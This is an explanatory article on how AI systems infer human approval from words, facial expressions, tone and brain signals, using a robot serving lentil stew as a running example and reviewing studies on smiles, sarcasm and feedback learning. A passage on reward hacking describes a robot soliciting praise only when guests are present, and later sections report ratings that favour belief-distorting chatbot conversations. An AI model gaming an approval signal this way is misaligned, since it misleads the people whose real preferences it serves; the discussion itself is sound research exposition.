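# When words and faces disagree about whether a person approves

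## What it takes to infer approval from words and faces

An AI system can learn what people want from how they respond to what it does. Researchers call this method reward inference. It means estimating from a person's behaviour how much they value what the system did, so that the system can train on the estimate. Engineers use it because, for most everyday tasks, nobody can write a formula in advance that scores every outcome the way a person would. The behaviour may be a rating, a spoken verdict, a laugh, a sigh or a frown, and a person's words do not always match their expression.

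Suppose a household robot cooks dinner. Its owner has asked it to use less salt, on a doctor's advice, and has come home tired. The robot serves a lentil stew. The owner tastes it, says "it's lovely" and gives a brief, flat smile. The robot has to cook again tomorrow, and whether it should make the same stew depends on what it infers from the owner's words and smile.

### From a reaction to a reward

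The robot cannot observe the owner's approval. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the person as having a hidden reward function, roughly a score for each thing the robot might do. That score affects how likely each reaction is, so the robot has to infer the score from the reaction it sees.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It treats any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which are often unstated. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should conclude that the person prefers stopping to whatever was coming next. In the paper's model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option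 stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward from the observed choice.

How much praise reveals depends on the set of replies the owner could have given. "It's lovely" is evidence that they liked the stew if they could just as easily have said "a bit bland", but it carries no information if good manners rule out every other reply. Suppose the owner says it after 90% of the dinners they like and 30% of the ones they don't. A robot that started at even odds should now be 75% confident that the owner liked the stew. If the owner is very courteous and the 30% rises to 80%, the same words justify only 53% confidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that because nobody shows the robot an implicit set of options, it may assume the wrong one and infer the wrong reward.

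Words are only one channel, meaning one route by which evidence of approval arrives. Tone of voice and the face are others, and many machine-learning papers call them modalities. Some of this evidence is explicit feedback, an evaluation that the person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a spoken verdict. The rest is implicit feedback, a reaction that the person does not offer as an evaluation but that a system reads as one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also use a household robot as an example, and their case of unintended feedback is an owner who grimaces while watching it clean badly. (They file spoken comments under implicit feedback, because software has to interpret them. For questions about approval it is more useful to go by the speaker's purpose.)

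Engineers are drawn to implicit feedback because people seldom give explicit feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages that users sent to chatbots. About 82% contained no explicit verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Faces and voices may provide more feedback, and some researchers have even trained a robot on brain recordings (*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2025).

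A reaction has to go through several steps before it changes what the robot does. A number on a slider can serve as feedback almost unchanged, but a statistical model has to turn a grimace into a number, and the robot must also work out what the grimace was about. The owner's smile might concern the stew, or a message that arrived on their phone as they lifted the spoon. Cui and colleagues point out that reactions can lag behind an event or anticipate it, and that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If the robot has several channels, it also needs to combine their evidence into one estimate, which is called fusion. More channels do not guarantee a better estimate. In the tests of *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025), models given sound and video together did not clearly beat the best single channel.

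Developers usually use the resulting scores to train a reward model, which predicts the evaluation a person would give. They then adjust the agent until its behaviour gets higher predicted scores. With a reward model, training can continue through thousands of trial dinners that no owner tastes. Peng and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on user reactions graded from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and it can grade answers to which nobody has reacted.

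From that point on, the agent is working to raise an estimate of approval, and there may be ways to do that without increasing the approval itself. This is reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define as a case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that even a stand-in that tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour can stop tracking it once an agent optimises the stand-in. For example, a robot that learned to ask "do you like it?" only when guests were at the table would hear "it's lovely" more often, even though the cooking would be no better.

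### Four things a reaction can be about

So far "approval" has stood for a single hidden quantity. In the dinner case it could mean at least four.

The owner mostly feels tired now. They think the stew is competently made but rather bland. They want the listener to believe that dinner was a success, perhaps out of habit or because the partner across the table chose the recipe. On reflection the next morning, with the blood-pressure monitor out, they are glad that the robot left out the salt.

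These four differ in the case of the stew. The feeling is low and has little to do with the food, the judgement is middling, the message is warm, and the considered view is favourable. A face is probably better evidence of the feeling than of the considered view, and the words are mainly evidence of the message. So a warm sentence and a flat smile need not conflict, because each may be accurate about a different thing.

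Experimenters can sometimes fix the meaning of people's reactions in advance. Cui and colleagues told the people watching their agent that their pay would rise and fall with its score, which gave everyone a known interest in the outcome. The owner's pay doesn't depend on the quality of the stew, so it can't fix the meaning of the owner's reactions.

Outside the laboratory, users are often annoyed when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, but their annoyance is poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 labels that treated it as such evidence, in a dataset of about 186,000. When they trained a model without that correction, it learned from those few hundred labels to disfavor refusals in general. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test items where refusing was the right answer, and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless requests,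 where the right response was to help.

A much larger set of ratings also shows a gap between approval in the moment and approval on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could leave them with distorted beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Approval was well below average where there were signs that someone had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that was not theirs, and those conversations often contained regret ("it wasn't me"). But approval stayed above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed. The ratings cover whole conversations, so they cannot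 show which reply pleased anyone, and they come only from people who chose to rate. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a thumbs up records what a person would stand by later.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several possible targets for an AI system, among them the preferences a person's behaviour reveals (such as reaching for the salt), the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their interests. He gives revealed preferences limited authority, since people often prefer things that harm them. Informed preferences are hard to infer in practice because someone has to correct for flaws in what people visibly choose, and observation alone does not show what to correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a compatible position, that preferences are evidence of a person's values and should not be the target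 themselves. Current practice mostly ignores this distinction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's evaluations, treats a passing taste and a deep moral commitment as the same kind of data.

In the stew example, then, better face-reading would help to infer the owner's feeling and perhaps their judgement. It would help very little with their considered view, which they may not have formed by the time they put the spoon down.

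### Three kinds of contradiction

Communication scholars use the term channel discrepancy when two channels, read separately, point to different attitudes. Macmillan's textbook passage *Nonverbal Communication Is More Believable Than Verbal Communication* gives the example of a brother who looks ashen and unshaven, avoids eye contact and insists that everything is great. Most people would believe his face over his words, assuming that he controls it less well. The passage adds that he may be fine, and growing a beard with the rest of his hockey team.

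Mismatches can also be large or small. *EmoMM* (2026), a test set for emotion-reading models, includes a stark case in which a speaker's words are affectionate while their eyes are red and their lips tremble. The owner's flat smile is a milder case because it is only less warm than the sentence. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) handles such differences by scoring the emotion in the words and in the voice separately, then converting the distance between them into a probability that they conflict.

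A number like that measures the size of the gap but not its cause. The cause depends largely on what the person is trying to do, and in the dinner case there are three possibilities.

The smile may be merely polite. Display rules are social norms about which emotions to show, to whom and when, and one of them is to smile at whoever brings the food. Ekman (1988), drawing on earlier work with Wallace Friesen, calls a smile a "phony smile" when the person puts it on while feeling nothing much. An owner who smiles like this is following a convention and has no strong feeling to hide.

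The owner may instead be masking, which means covering a felt emotion with the expression of another. Perhaps they hate lentils and are irritated to see them again, but would rather not talk about it. Ekman calls this a masking smile, in which the person means to hide a strong negative feeling. Any sign of that feeling the robot notices would be leakage, the supposed escape of a concealed feeling through a channel the person controls poorly. The Paul Ekman Group's *science of smiling* also describes a "miserable smile", which people add to an open show of distress to comment on it without hiding it.

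The last possibility is sarcasm. The stew is burnt, and "it's lovely" is a complaint. In *Introducing RISC*, Rothermich and Pell (2015) note that a sarcastic speaker, unlike a liar, wants the listener to notice the insincerity. They filmed actors giving the same positive reply sincerely, sarcastically and as a white lie, and asked 31 viewers to identify the intention. On a scale corrected for guessing habits, where 1 is perfect, viewers scored 0.90 for literal remarks, 0.70 for white lies and 0.68 for sarcasm. The actors were amateurs following a script, so the figures may not carry over to everyday conversation, but they do show that people can misjudge a speaker's intention when the words are identical.

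A designer might hope to avoid that work with a fixed rule, such as "trust the words" or "trust the face". Each fails somewhere.

| What the owner is doing | A robot that trusts the words | A robot that trusts the face |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling politely over an acceptable stew | Rates the stew too high | May take the flatness for dislike and rate it too low |
| Masking dislike | Rates it too high | Rates it too high, unless the dislike leaks |
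| Being sarcastic about a burnt stew | Gets the verdict backwards | Gets it right if the face is sour, and may miss it if the face is blank or smiling |

The bottom right cell matters because Rothermich and Pell list smiling and a completely blank face among the known visual markers of irony. They also describe the reverse of sarcasm, in which a friend affectionately says "You're a terrible cook!" Context helped their viewers, whose overall scores rose from 0.75 to 0.82 when a scene began with an overheard phone call that revealed the speaker's real opinion. A robot that knows the stew is burnt has a similar advantage.

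The alternative to a fixed rule is a model of how this owner produces words and smiles, and that model will be wrong to some extent. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the model of the person, if chosen to do the most damage, can throw the inferred reward off by an arbitrarily large amount. But they also proved that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Those conditions require, among other things, that once a response starts to become less likely as the outcome improves, it never becomes more likely again.

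Their work concerns demonstrations, such as people playing a lunar-landing game, rather than conversation, but the requirement can also be applied to an owner's comments on a stew. A polite owner can meet it by becoming steadily more likely to say "it's lovely" as the stew improves, even if they were already likely to say it about a bad one. A sarcastic owner doesn't meet it, because they say "it's lovely" about burnt stew and excellent stew but rarely about anything in between. The reassuring result then no longer applies, and a robot that assumes the praise is sincere will mistake the burnt stew for a good one.

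## How machines have been trained on people's reactions

The simplest way to train a robot on praise is to give each word a fixed reward. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from 2010 in which "excellent" earned the learner 50 points and "terrible" took away 50. The software ignored tone of voice, so a sarcastic "excellent" earned the same 50 points as a sincere one.

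Researchers have since trained machines on faces, voices and brain activity, often with results better than chance. But these studies include few people like the owner in the stew example, whose words and face disagree. Most experimenters either told people to keep their signals consistent or recorded only one kind of signal, so their accuracy figures come mostly from people who had little reason to hide anything.

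### From a face to a reward

To learn from its owner's face, the dinner robot would first need a recording. For EMPATHIC, the most complete system of this kind, Cui and colleagues filmed people at 30 frames a second. A raw frame shows hair, glasses and lighting as well as expression, so software reduces it to a few dozen measurements. Many systems use facial action units, numbered movements of the face such as raising the inner eyebrows (unit 1) or pulling up the corners of the lips (unit 12). Cui and colleagues also tracked the head. Because a nod is a movement, they subtracted the head's average pose and measured how quickly it rocked back and forth. For speech, the usual measurements are pitch, loudness (the average size of the sound wave) and energy (the average of its square).

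The robot then has to work out which of its actions the person was reacting to. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009 for training agents with button presses, uses a probability distribution over how long people take to respond. If 60% of responses come between half a second and one second after an action, whatever the agent was doing between half a second and one second before the press gets 60% of the credit. Cui and colleagues found that most facial reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The best-performing version of their network used input only from the event and the moments after it, so it had to wait briefly before each prediction.

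The designer then has to turn the measurements into a reward, either by writing a rule by hand, with +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown, or by training a model on examples labeled with the right answer. The label may come from a second channel, such as a button the person pressed at the same moment, or from a task whose score the experimenters already know. If the label comes from the button and a person smiles while pressing "bad", training treats a positive reading of the smile as the model's error, not as a contradiction between the person's two signals.

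The last step is to change the agent's behaviour. A TAMER agent predicts the feedback R(s, a) it will get for taking action a in situation s. When feedback h arrives, the agent computes the error h − R(s, a) and moves its prediction part of the way towards h. In the simplest case, if the prediction was 0.2, the feedback was 1 and the agent corrects a tenth of the error, the new prediction is 0.28. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

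### Faces made on request

Early experiments relied on people making their faces easy for software to read. In a 2007 study by Joost Broekens, a robot learned faster when its reward combined the ordinary task reward with a fixed bonus or penalty for the expression of a person watching it. The person had to wear nine stickers so that the software could track their face.

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) used neither the stickers nor the fixed bonus. Its agent controlled a simulated gripper, a stand-in for a prosthetic hand, and had to choose the grip the user wanted for each object. When it chose the wrong grip, the user pressed a button, which deducted 5 from the agent's reward and sent the gripper back to the start. Ten times a second the agent also received the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, but it received no information about the object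 or the grip. From the button presses it learned which expressions tended to come before a penalty, and so how much future reward to expect after each one. Eventually it cycled through the grips until the user looked pleased, and only then moved forward.

In the hardest version of the task, every object was new. Over 15 grasps, the user pressed the button 137.4 times on average with the face-reading agent and 623.6 times with an agent that could not see the user's face.

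That difference probably overstates how useful faces are. The second agent knew each object only by an arbitrary label, so nothing it learned about one object could help with the next. In simpler tests with two grips, it did better than the agent that read faces. All the data came from one well-trained user, who was told to show pleasure or displeasure with "simple, repeatable" expressions. The user did not know which agent was running, which strengthens the design. But the face worked much like a second button, because the user was supposed to frown at the same things that called for a button press, which removed any contradiction between the two.

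In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, spend up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers could use data from 498 of them. They told about half of these visitors that the agent would also learn from their faces, and that they should look happy or sad to match the key. In fact, only the keys trained the agent. Separately, some visitors saw a leaderboard comparing their agent's score with those of agents trained by relatives or friends in the same room.

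The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press. They tested it on people who weren't in the training videos. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | Told to use the keys | Told to use the keys and their face |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Telling visitors to use their faces made their expressions easier to read. Measurements suggest this was because they moved their facial muscles more, especially around the mouth, and Li and colleagues conclude that they exaggerated. But an expression made to teach a machine is explicit feedback, like a key press. The closest guide to someone eating dinner with no thought of training a machine is the 66% in the top left cell, though even that figure comes from people who were concentrating on teaching.

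The leaderboard raised accuracy more than the instruction did, without anyone mentioning faces. Perhaps people's faces are more informative when they care about the result. The participants may also have been exaggerating their expressions for their families, although the desks pointed away from one another.

The researchers tested whether 66% or 78% is good enough to learn from by replaying each recorded session with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, the agent did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, its score reached about 10, compared with about 20 if every guess had been right. Finishing a level was worth 100. The network's task was also easier than a household robot's would be, because it processed faces only when somebody had just pressed a key, so it never had to determine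 whether a smile was about Mario.

The instruction removed contradictions between face and key in the two groups that heard it, at least among people who obeyed. In the other two groups, a visitor who grinned while pressing the "bad" key added to the network's error rate. About a third of the network's guesses in the first group were wrong. Some of those faces must have been blank, some must have been misread, and some may have disagreed with the key, but the study did not separate these cases. Speech could not help separate them either, because the researchers discarded the video of 31 people for reasons that included talking.

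### Reactions nobody asked for

Cui and colleagues wanted unposed reactions, so they told their 17 participants only that they were recording reactions for research. Each participant received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 a session to lease a simulated driverless taxi. Participants earned $6 for every passenger and lost $1 when the taxi hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. They could also choose the taxi's appearance, because the researchers hoped that choosing would make them care more. The taxi was designed to drive erratically, and it sometimes aimed for parked cars.

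The researchers trained a network to estimate, from a person's face and head alone, whether the taxi had just gained 6, lost 1 or lost 5. These payments supplied the right answers, so the researchers needed no second channel.

Six of the researchers first tried a similar task. They watched a participant's face next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would give, they averaged 0.21. Their scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the highest was reliably above chance. The network also beat chance on sessions it had not been trained on.

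In a live test, the agent tracked the probability that each of the six possible rankings was correct. After each event it multiplied each probability by how well that ranking fitted the person's reaction, then drove as the most likely ranking recommended. Ten new people watched one session each. In nine of those sessions the taxi earned more than a randomly driven one would have, and in seven the agent ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best driving. The network also carried over to a different task, in which 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. Averaged across viewers, its ranking of eight arm movements agreed fairly well with the true one, at 0.70 on the same scale.

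Smiles made up a large share of the gestures that the researchers labelled by hand, but they had no strong connection with either gains or losses. Nods tended to follow good events, and frowning eyebrows tended to follow bad ones. A robot programmed to count each smile as +1 would therefore have learned very little from these people. They presumably smiled for other reasons, perhaps because it was absurd to see the taxi hit a parked car, even though they lost money when it did.

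EMPATHIC comes closer than the museum study to showing how useful unprompted facial expressions are, though its participants were mostly computer science students who only had to watch. It recorded only faces and head movements, so it did not examine contradictions between words and faces. The participants also had no one to be polite to, since the taxi had no feelings and nobody had told them that it might learn from their faces.

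### Faces that fade

All these experiments were short, and people react differently to a machine once it is no longer new. In the museum, visitors pressed the keys often at first and then much less, which was one reason researchers turned to facial expressions. If visitors' faces still showed reactions after they tired of pressing keys, those expressions could supply the missing feedback.

In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found that people's faces also became less expressive over time. In the larger of their two datasets, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot called Nao, pressing keys to tell it how it was doing. In some games, Nao's spaceship crossed to the player's side to help. The researchers added up the strength of all the facial action units during these visits as a rough measure of expressiveness. Players were more expressive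 during every visit in games three and four than during the visits in games five and six.

Part of that drop may have another cause. In the last two games the robot came over only once, after finishing off its own enemies, which was arguably a less welcome kind of visit. Comparing visits within games three and four is fairer, because the robot made three in each game. Players reacted more to the first visit of game three than to the last visit of game four.

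In the second dataset, a robot photographer took six photographs of each of 40 people, telling jokes or moving its head before each shot. People's expressiveness fell slightly over the robot's 24 actions, though the decline explained little of the variation between moments. Expressiveness rose over the four actions leading up to each photograph. People seem to warm up for each picture while gradually losing interest in the robot.

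A blank face becomes weaker evidence of dislike if a person smiles less as they get used to a robot. Suppose that in the robot's first week the owner smiles at 80% of the dinners they like and 20% of those they don't. If the robot starts at even odds, a blank face should lower its estimate of the chance that they liked the meal to 20%. Three months later, the owner smiles at only 30% of the dinners they like and 10% of those they don't, so a blank face should lower the estimate only to about 44%. If the robot still uses the first week's figures, it will go down to 20% again and may drop a recipe the owner likes. It will also wrongly detect a contradiction whenever the owner says "it's lovely" with a straight face.

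Candon and colleagues recommend that models use the history of an interaction, whereas most use only the last few seconds. Their Space Invaders recordings contain both faces and deliberate feedback, so researchers could use them to measure how often the two disagree, though the paper does not do this.

### Tone of voice and brain signals

Tone of voice is harder to study on its own because it comes with words. Knierim and colleagues therefore limited the speaker to "yes" and "no". Their 28 participants worked in pairs. One, the teacher, watched and spoke to a character on a grid that had to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs. The other steered the character and could hear the teacher but could not see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs. The teacher believed that a learning program was listening rather than a person.

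Teachers generally said "no" louder than "yes", and the difference was clear for 13 of the 14. To test whether tone also showed how good or bad a move was, the researchers coded "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, multiplied this by the loudness, and compared the result with how far the move fell short of the best one available. The correlation was significant for only three teachers, and weak for all three. One of them gave more forceful praise for worse moves, and there was no reliable effect across the whole group. Even the positive correlations may partly reflect the words, because the measure includes the sign of "yes" or "no".

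Multiplying in this way also prevents the measure from capturing contradictions between words and tone. A listless "yes" gets a small positive score and a hearty one a large positive score, so no tone of voice can make "yes" count as criticism. A sarcastic "oh, YES" as the character walks into a bomb counts as strong praise.

When the researchers added tone to a TAMER agent and tested it on four recorded sessions, it chose the best move more often in three of them. They then recorded one person saying "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games. In two of the games, a higher-pitched "yes" tended to accompany larger gains, and a higher-pitched "no" worse results. An agent trained with this speech scored higher in all three games. In Space Invaders, for example, its score rose from about 1,235 to 1,781 points. But the researchers added the words and the pitch at the same time and reported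 the best of three training runs, so it is hard to say how much the tone contributed. They think words show whether an outcome was good and tone shows by how much. That may be right when a teacher says only "yes" and "no" and means them, but it would not help a robot much with sarcasm.

Brain signals might reveal reactions that people hide out of politeness. When people see a mistake, they automatically produce a characteristic brain response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a program estimated the probability p that a recording contained this response, and the robot received a reward of 1 − p. For example, if the estimate was 80%, the robot received 0.2. The researchers combined this with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

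The simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past other objects. Late in training it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% with the ordinary rewards alone and 54% with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand. The program recognised most people's error responses with 70 to 90% accuracy, so the arm was learning from a fairly unreliable signal.

However, nobody watched that arm during training. The researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. The result is good evidence that an agent can use noisy error signals, but much weaker evidence that it could learn from a live person whose reactions depend on what it does. The experiment also used no words or faces, so it did not test what happens when they conflict with a brain signal. An error is also different from something a person dislikes. An owner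 who hates lentils may not register the robot's choice of lentil stew as a mistake if they expected it.

### Voice assistants

A company with a voice product can collect far more reactions than any laboratory can. Hume AI, which Alan Cowen founded in 2021, has presented itself as doing something like this. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Cowen, a psychologist who had led emotion research at Google, proposed training algorithms to treat people's emotional behaviour as a sign that something had gone right or wrong. One of his examples was the exasperated tone people use with a chatbot, hoping it will learn from its mistake.

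Two years later the company released a voice assistant called EVI. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertised that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve", with happiness and satisfaction as the goal. It also claims that a model using the caller's voice made 2.8 times fewer errors in judging the quality of customer service calls than one using the language alone. If that is right, the voice carries information about satisfaction that the words leave out. But the page does not explain how EVI learned from reactions or give any evidence that it improved. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming* quotes the company's complaint at the launch that the usual alternative, "superficial human ratings", was holding AI back.

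Hume AI later described its training differently. For EVI 3, released in 2025, the company reported using reinforcement learning to find "the preferred qualities of any human voice". Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of technology companies, calls the technique "reinforcement learning from human expression", which suggests that users' expressions supply the reward. Hume AI's own description is about how the assistant should sound, and leaves open whose preferences the company used.

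By 2026 human ratings were central again. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that the reward for a voice model should rest on large numbers of human judgements of the audio itself, because a transcript loses much of what matters. It also argues for separating this reward from the one for completing the task, so that a model cannot make up for steamrolling an upset customer by finishing the booking. Hume AI now sells this kind of data to other developers and offers them a "gym" for collecting human preferences about voice models in settings such as customer service and medical conversations.

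A rater's judgement is different evidence from a user's reaction. If a user says "that's fine" in a strained voice, the rater has no reason to be polite to the assistant and can mark it down for carrying on regardless. But the rater is guessing how the user felt, and the user never gets to correct the guess. Hume AI wants such a reward to measure, among other things, whether the assistant responded to what the user's voice conveyed as well as their words, so the company does treat a mismatch between the two as something to train on. It gives no figures for how often voice and words disagree, or how often its raters are right about which to believe.

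## Polite smiles and masked displeasure

Reading approval from a face, whether by a paid rater or a trained model, requires some account of why people smile. Psychologists have two main accounts, which differ on whether the owner's flat smile at the stew covers a truer expression or is simply a message to whoever made dinner.

### Two accounts of the face

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen hold that a face expresses emotion unless something intervenes. An event such as a nasty taste triggers an emotion, which sets off an automatic pattern of muscle movements that is much the same in every culture. Display rules, such as smiling at the cook, can then change what other people see. An owner who dislikes the stew would begin to look disgusted but smile instead to follow the rule, though some of the disgust might still show.

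Alan Fridlund rejects this picture. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, he explains that in the 1990s he began to treat human faces like animal signals, which serve what the animal wants from others at that moment. According to Crivelli and Fridlund in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, a smile invites someone to play or be friendly, a scowl presses them to give way, and a pout asks for comfort. On this account, the owner's smile and the words "it's lovely" are both attempts to have a pleasant evening, and there is no truer expression underneath the smile.

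If Ekman and Friesen are right, a robot with a good enough camera might be able to tell what the owner thinks of the stew from whatever the smile fails to hide. On Fridlund's account, the smile is better evidence of what the owner will do next, such as staying friendly, than of whether they like the stew.

The two accounts also make different predictions about how being with other people affects facial expressions. Ekman and Friesen would expect a person alone to show what they feel, since nobody is there to be polite to, and a person in company to show something different whenever a display rule applies. Fridlund would expect faces to change with the audience even when the feeling stays the same. He accepts that people make faces alone, but thinks they do so because they have someone or something in mind, such as an absent friend, a god or a crashing computer.

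Both sides can explain away awkward results. Crivelli and Fridlund complain that psychologists appeal to display rules only when a face fails to match the predicted emotion. But one could explain any solitary smile just as conveniently by saying the person imagined an audience. Researchers have at least tested that idea, and Crivelli and Fridlund report that people's facial expressions do vary with imagined company.

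### Bowlers, judo fighters and laboratory volunteers

Bowling is a good test of the two accounts because bowlers have their backs to their friends when the ball hits the pins. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, watched people bowl 1,793 balls and found that they often smiled while looking at or talking to others, but not necessarily after a good score. In a second study, of 166 balls, they compared bowlers' behavior while facing the pins with their behavior after turning round. According to All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling*, 4% smiled at the pins after a strike or spare, and 42% smiled once they had turned to face their friends.

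The 4% is hard for Ekman and Friesen to explain, because no display rule obviously requires bowlers to hide their pleasure while facing the pins. Perhaps the bowlers were still concentrating, or did not feel the pleasure until a second later. The researchers also inferred pleasure from the score rather than asking the bowlers how they felt. They did find some link between emotion and smiling elsewhere. Among 3,726 faces at an ice hockey game, fans smiled when they were socially involved, but also after events that favoured their team. Pedestrians were much more likely to smile if they were talking, and only slightly more likely in good weather than in bad.

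Crivelli and Fridlund describe similar results for judo. Only about 20% of the winners of medal matches showed the smile that Ekman's account predicts, and contact with the audience, not the medal, predicted a smile. In another experiment, volunteers left a laboratory and found a bright green furnished room where there had been a bare corridor. Those with a friend looked more surprised than those who were alone or with a stranger, but did not report feeling more surprised.

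Laboratory experiments allow a broader test because researchers can ask people what they felt. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled such studies for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and a full or partial one about 23% of the time. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably appear with their predicted faces.

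Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They pointed out that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. They also thought it should have been larger, because the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and the meta-analysis excluded designs that compare a person with themselves across situations.

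Part of this dispute is about what "reliably" means. An association between expression and feeling can be strong by the standards of social psychology and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one dinner. If people felt pleased half the time and smiled half the time, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that face and feeling matched in 65% of cases, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

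A robot would also need to know how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion supposedly linked to it, and most studies do not report this. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, she says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. At other times they may cry, widen their eyes or smile, and people also scowl when they are not angry.

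### Smiles that reach the eyes

Ekman thought observers could do better by looking at the eyes. Every smile pulls up the corners of the lips. In a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye also contracts, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. This smile is named after Duchenne de Boulogne, who described it in 1862. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* recounts his earlier experiments, in which he used electricity to make individual facial muscles contract. Ekman and his colleagues proposed that contraction of the eye muscle indicates real enjoyment, and that a smile without it is either false or connected with an unpleasant feeling.

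In *The Duchenne smile*, Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990) recorded the faces and brain activity of people who watched pleasant and unpleasant films one at a time, and asked them how they felt. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and were linked to reports of positive emotion and to differences in activity between the two sides of the brain. Other smiles showed none of these connections.

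But nobody in that experiment had a reason to fake a smile. In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) compared people who smiled spontaneously at amusing material with people who posed a smile on instruction. The proportions of Duchenne smiles, which involve the muscle around the eyes, were similar. Other volunteers who viewed a selection of the smiles tended to rate the spontaneous and posed ones differently, so the faces apparently differed in some way other than the use of the eye muscle.

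The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes another experiment, which closely resembles the case of the polite owner. Gunnery and her colleagues asked 96 students to act out real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, or fake pleasure, such as receiving a present they did not like. Duchenne smiles made up 31% of the smiles when students acted out real pleasure and 24% when they acted out fake pleasure. If a robot began at even odds and those rates applied to its owner, seeing a smile with wrinkles around the eyes would raise its confidence that the pleasure was real to only 56%. But the students were acting in both cases, so the rate for people who really are pleased may not be 31%.

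Krumhuber and Manstead suggested that the eye muscle may contract when people smile hard, whatever they feel. If pleased people tend to smile harder, the muscle will seem to indicate pleasure even though the mouth already provides the same information, which could explain why the muscle looked so informative in 1990.

Girard, Shandar and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, studied 751 smiles from 136 people. The volunteers heard a joke, improvised a silly song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water for as long as they could. After each task they rated how happy or amused they had felt. Trained coders scored how strongly the mouth and eyes moved in each smile.

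A smile that was one standard deviation stronger around the eyes went with 0.22 standard deviations more amusement. When the researchers controlled for the strength of the mouth movement, this fell to 0.08, and the true value could plausibly have been zero. The corresponding figure for the mouth movement was 0.25. The strength of the mouth movement also predicted how strongly the eye muscle contracted, more than twelve times as strongly as amusement did.

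Among very strong smiles, though, stronger eye movement still went with somewhat more amusement. The volunteers also rated whole tasks rather than single smiles, which may have hidden some of the connection between a smile and the feeling at that moment. Even so, a robot that has already measured its owner's mouth would gain little by also checking the eyes.

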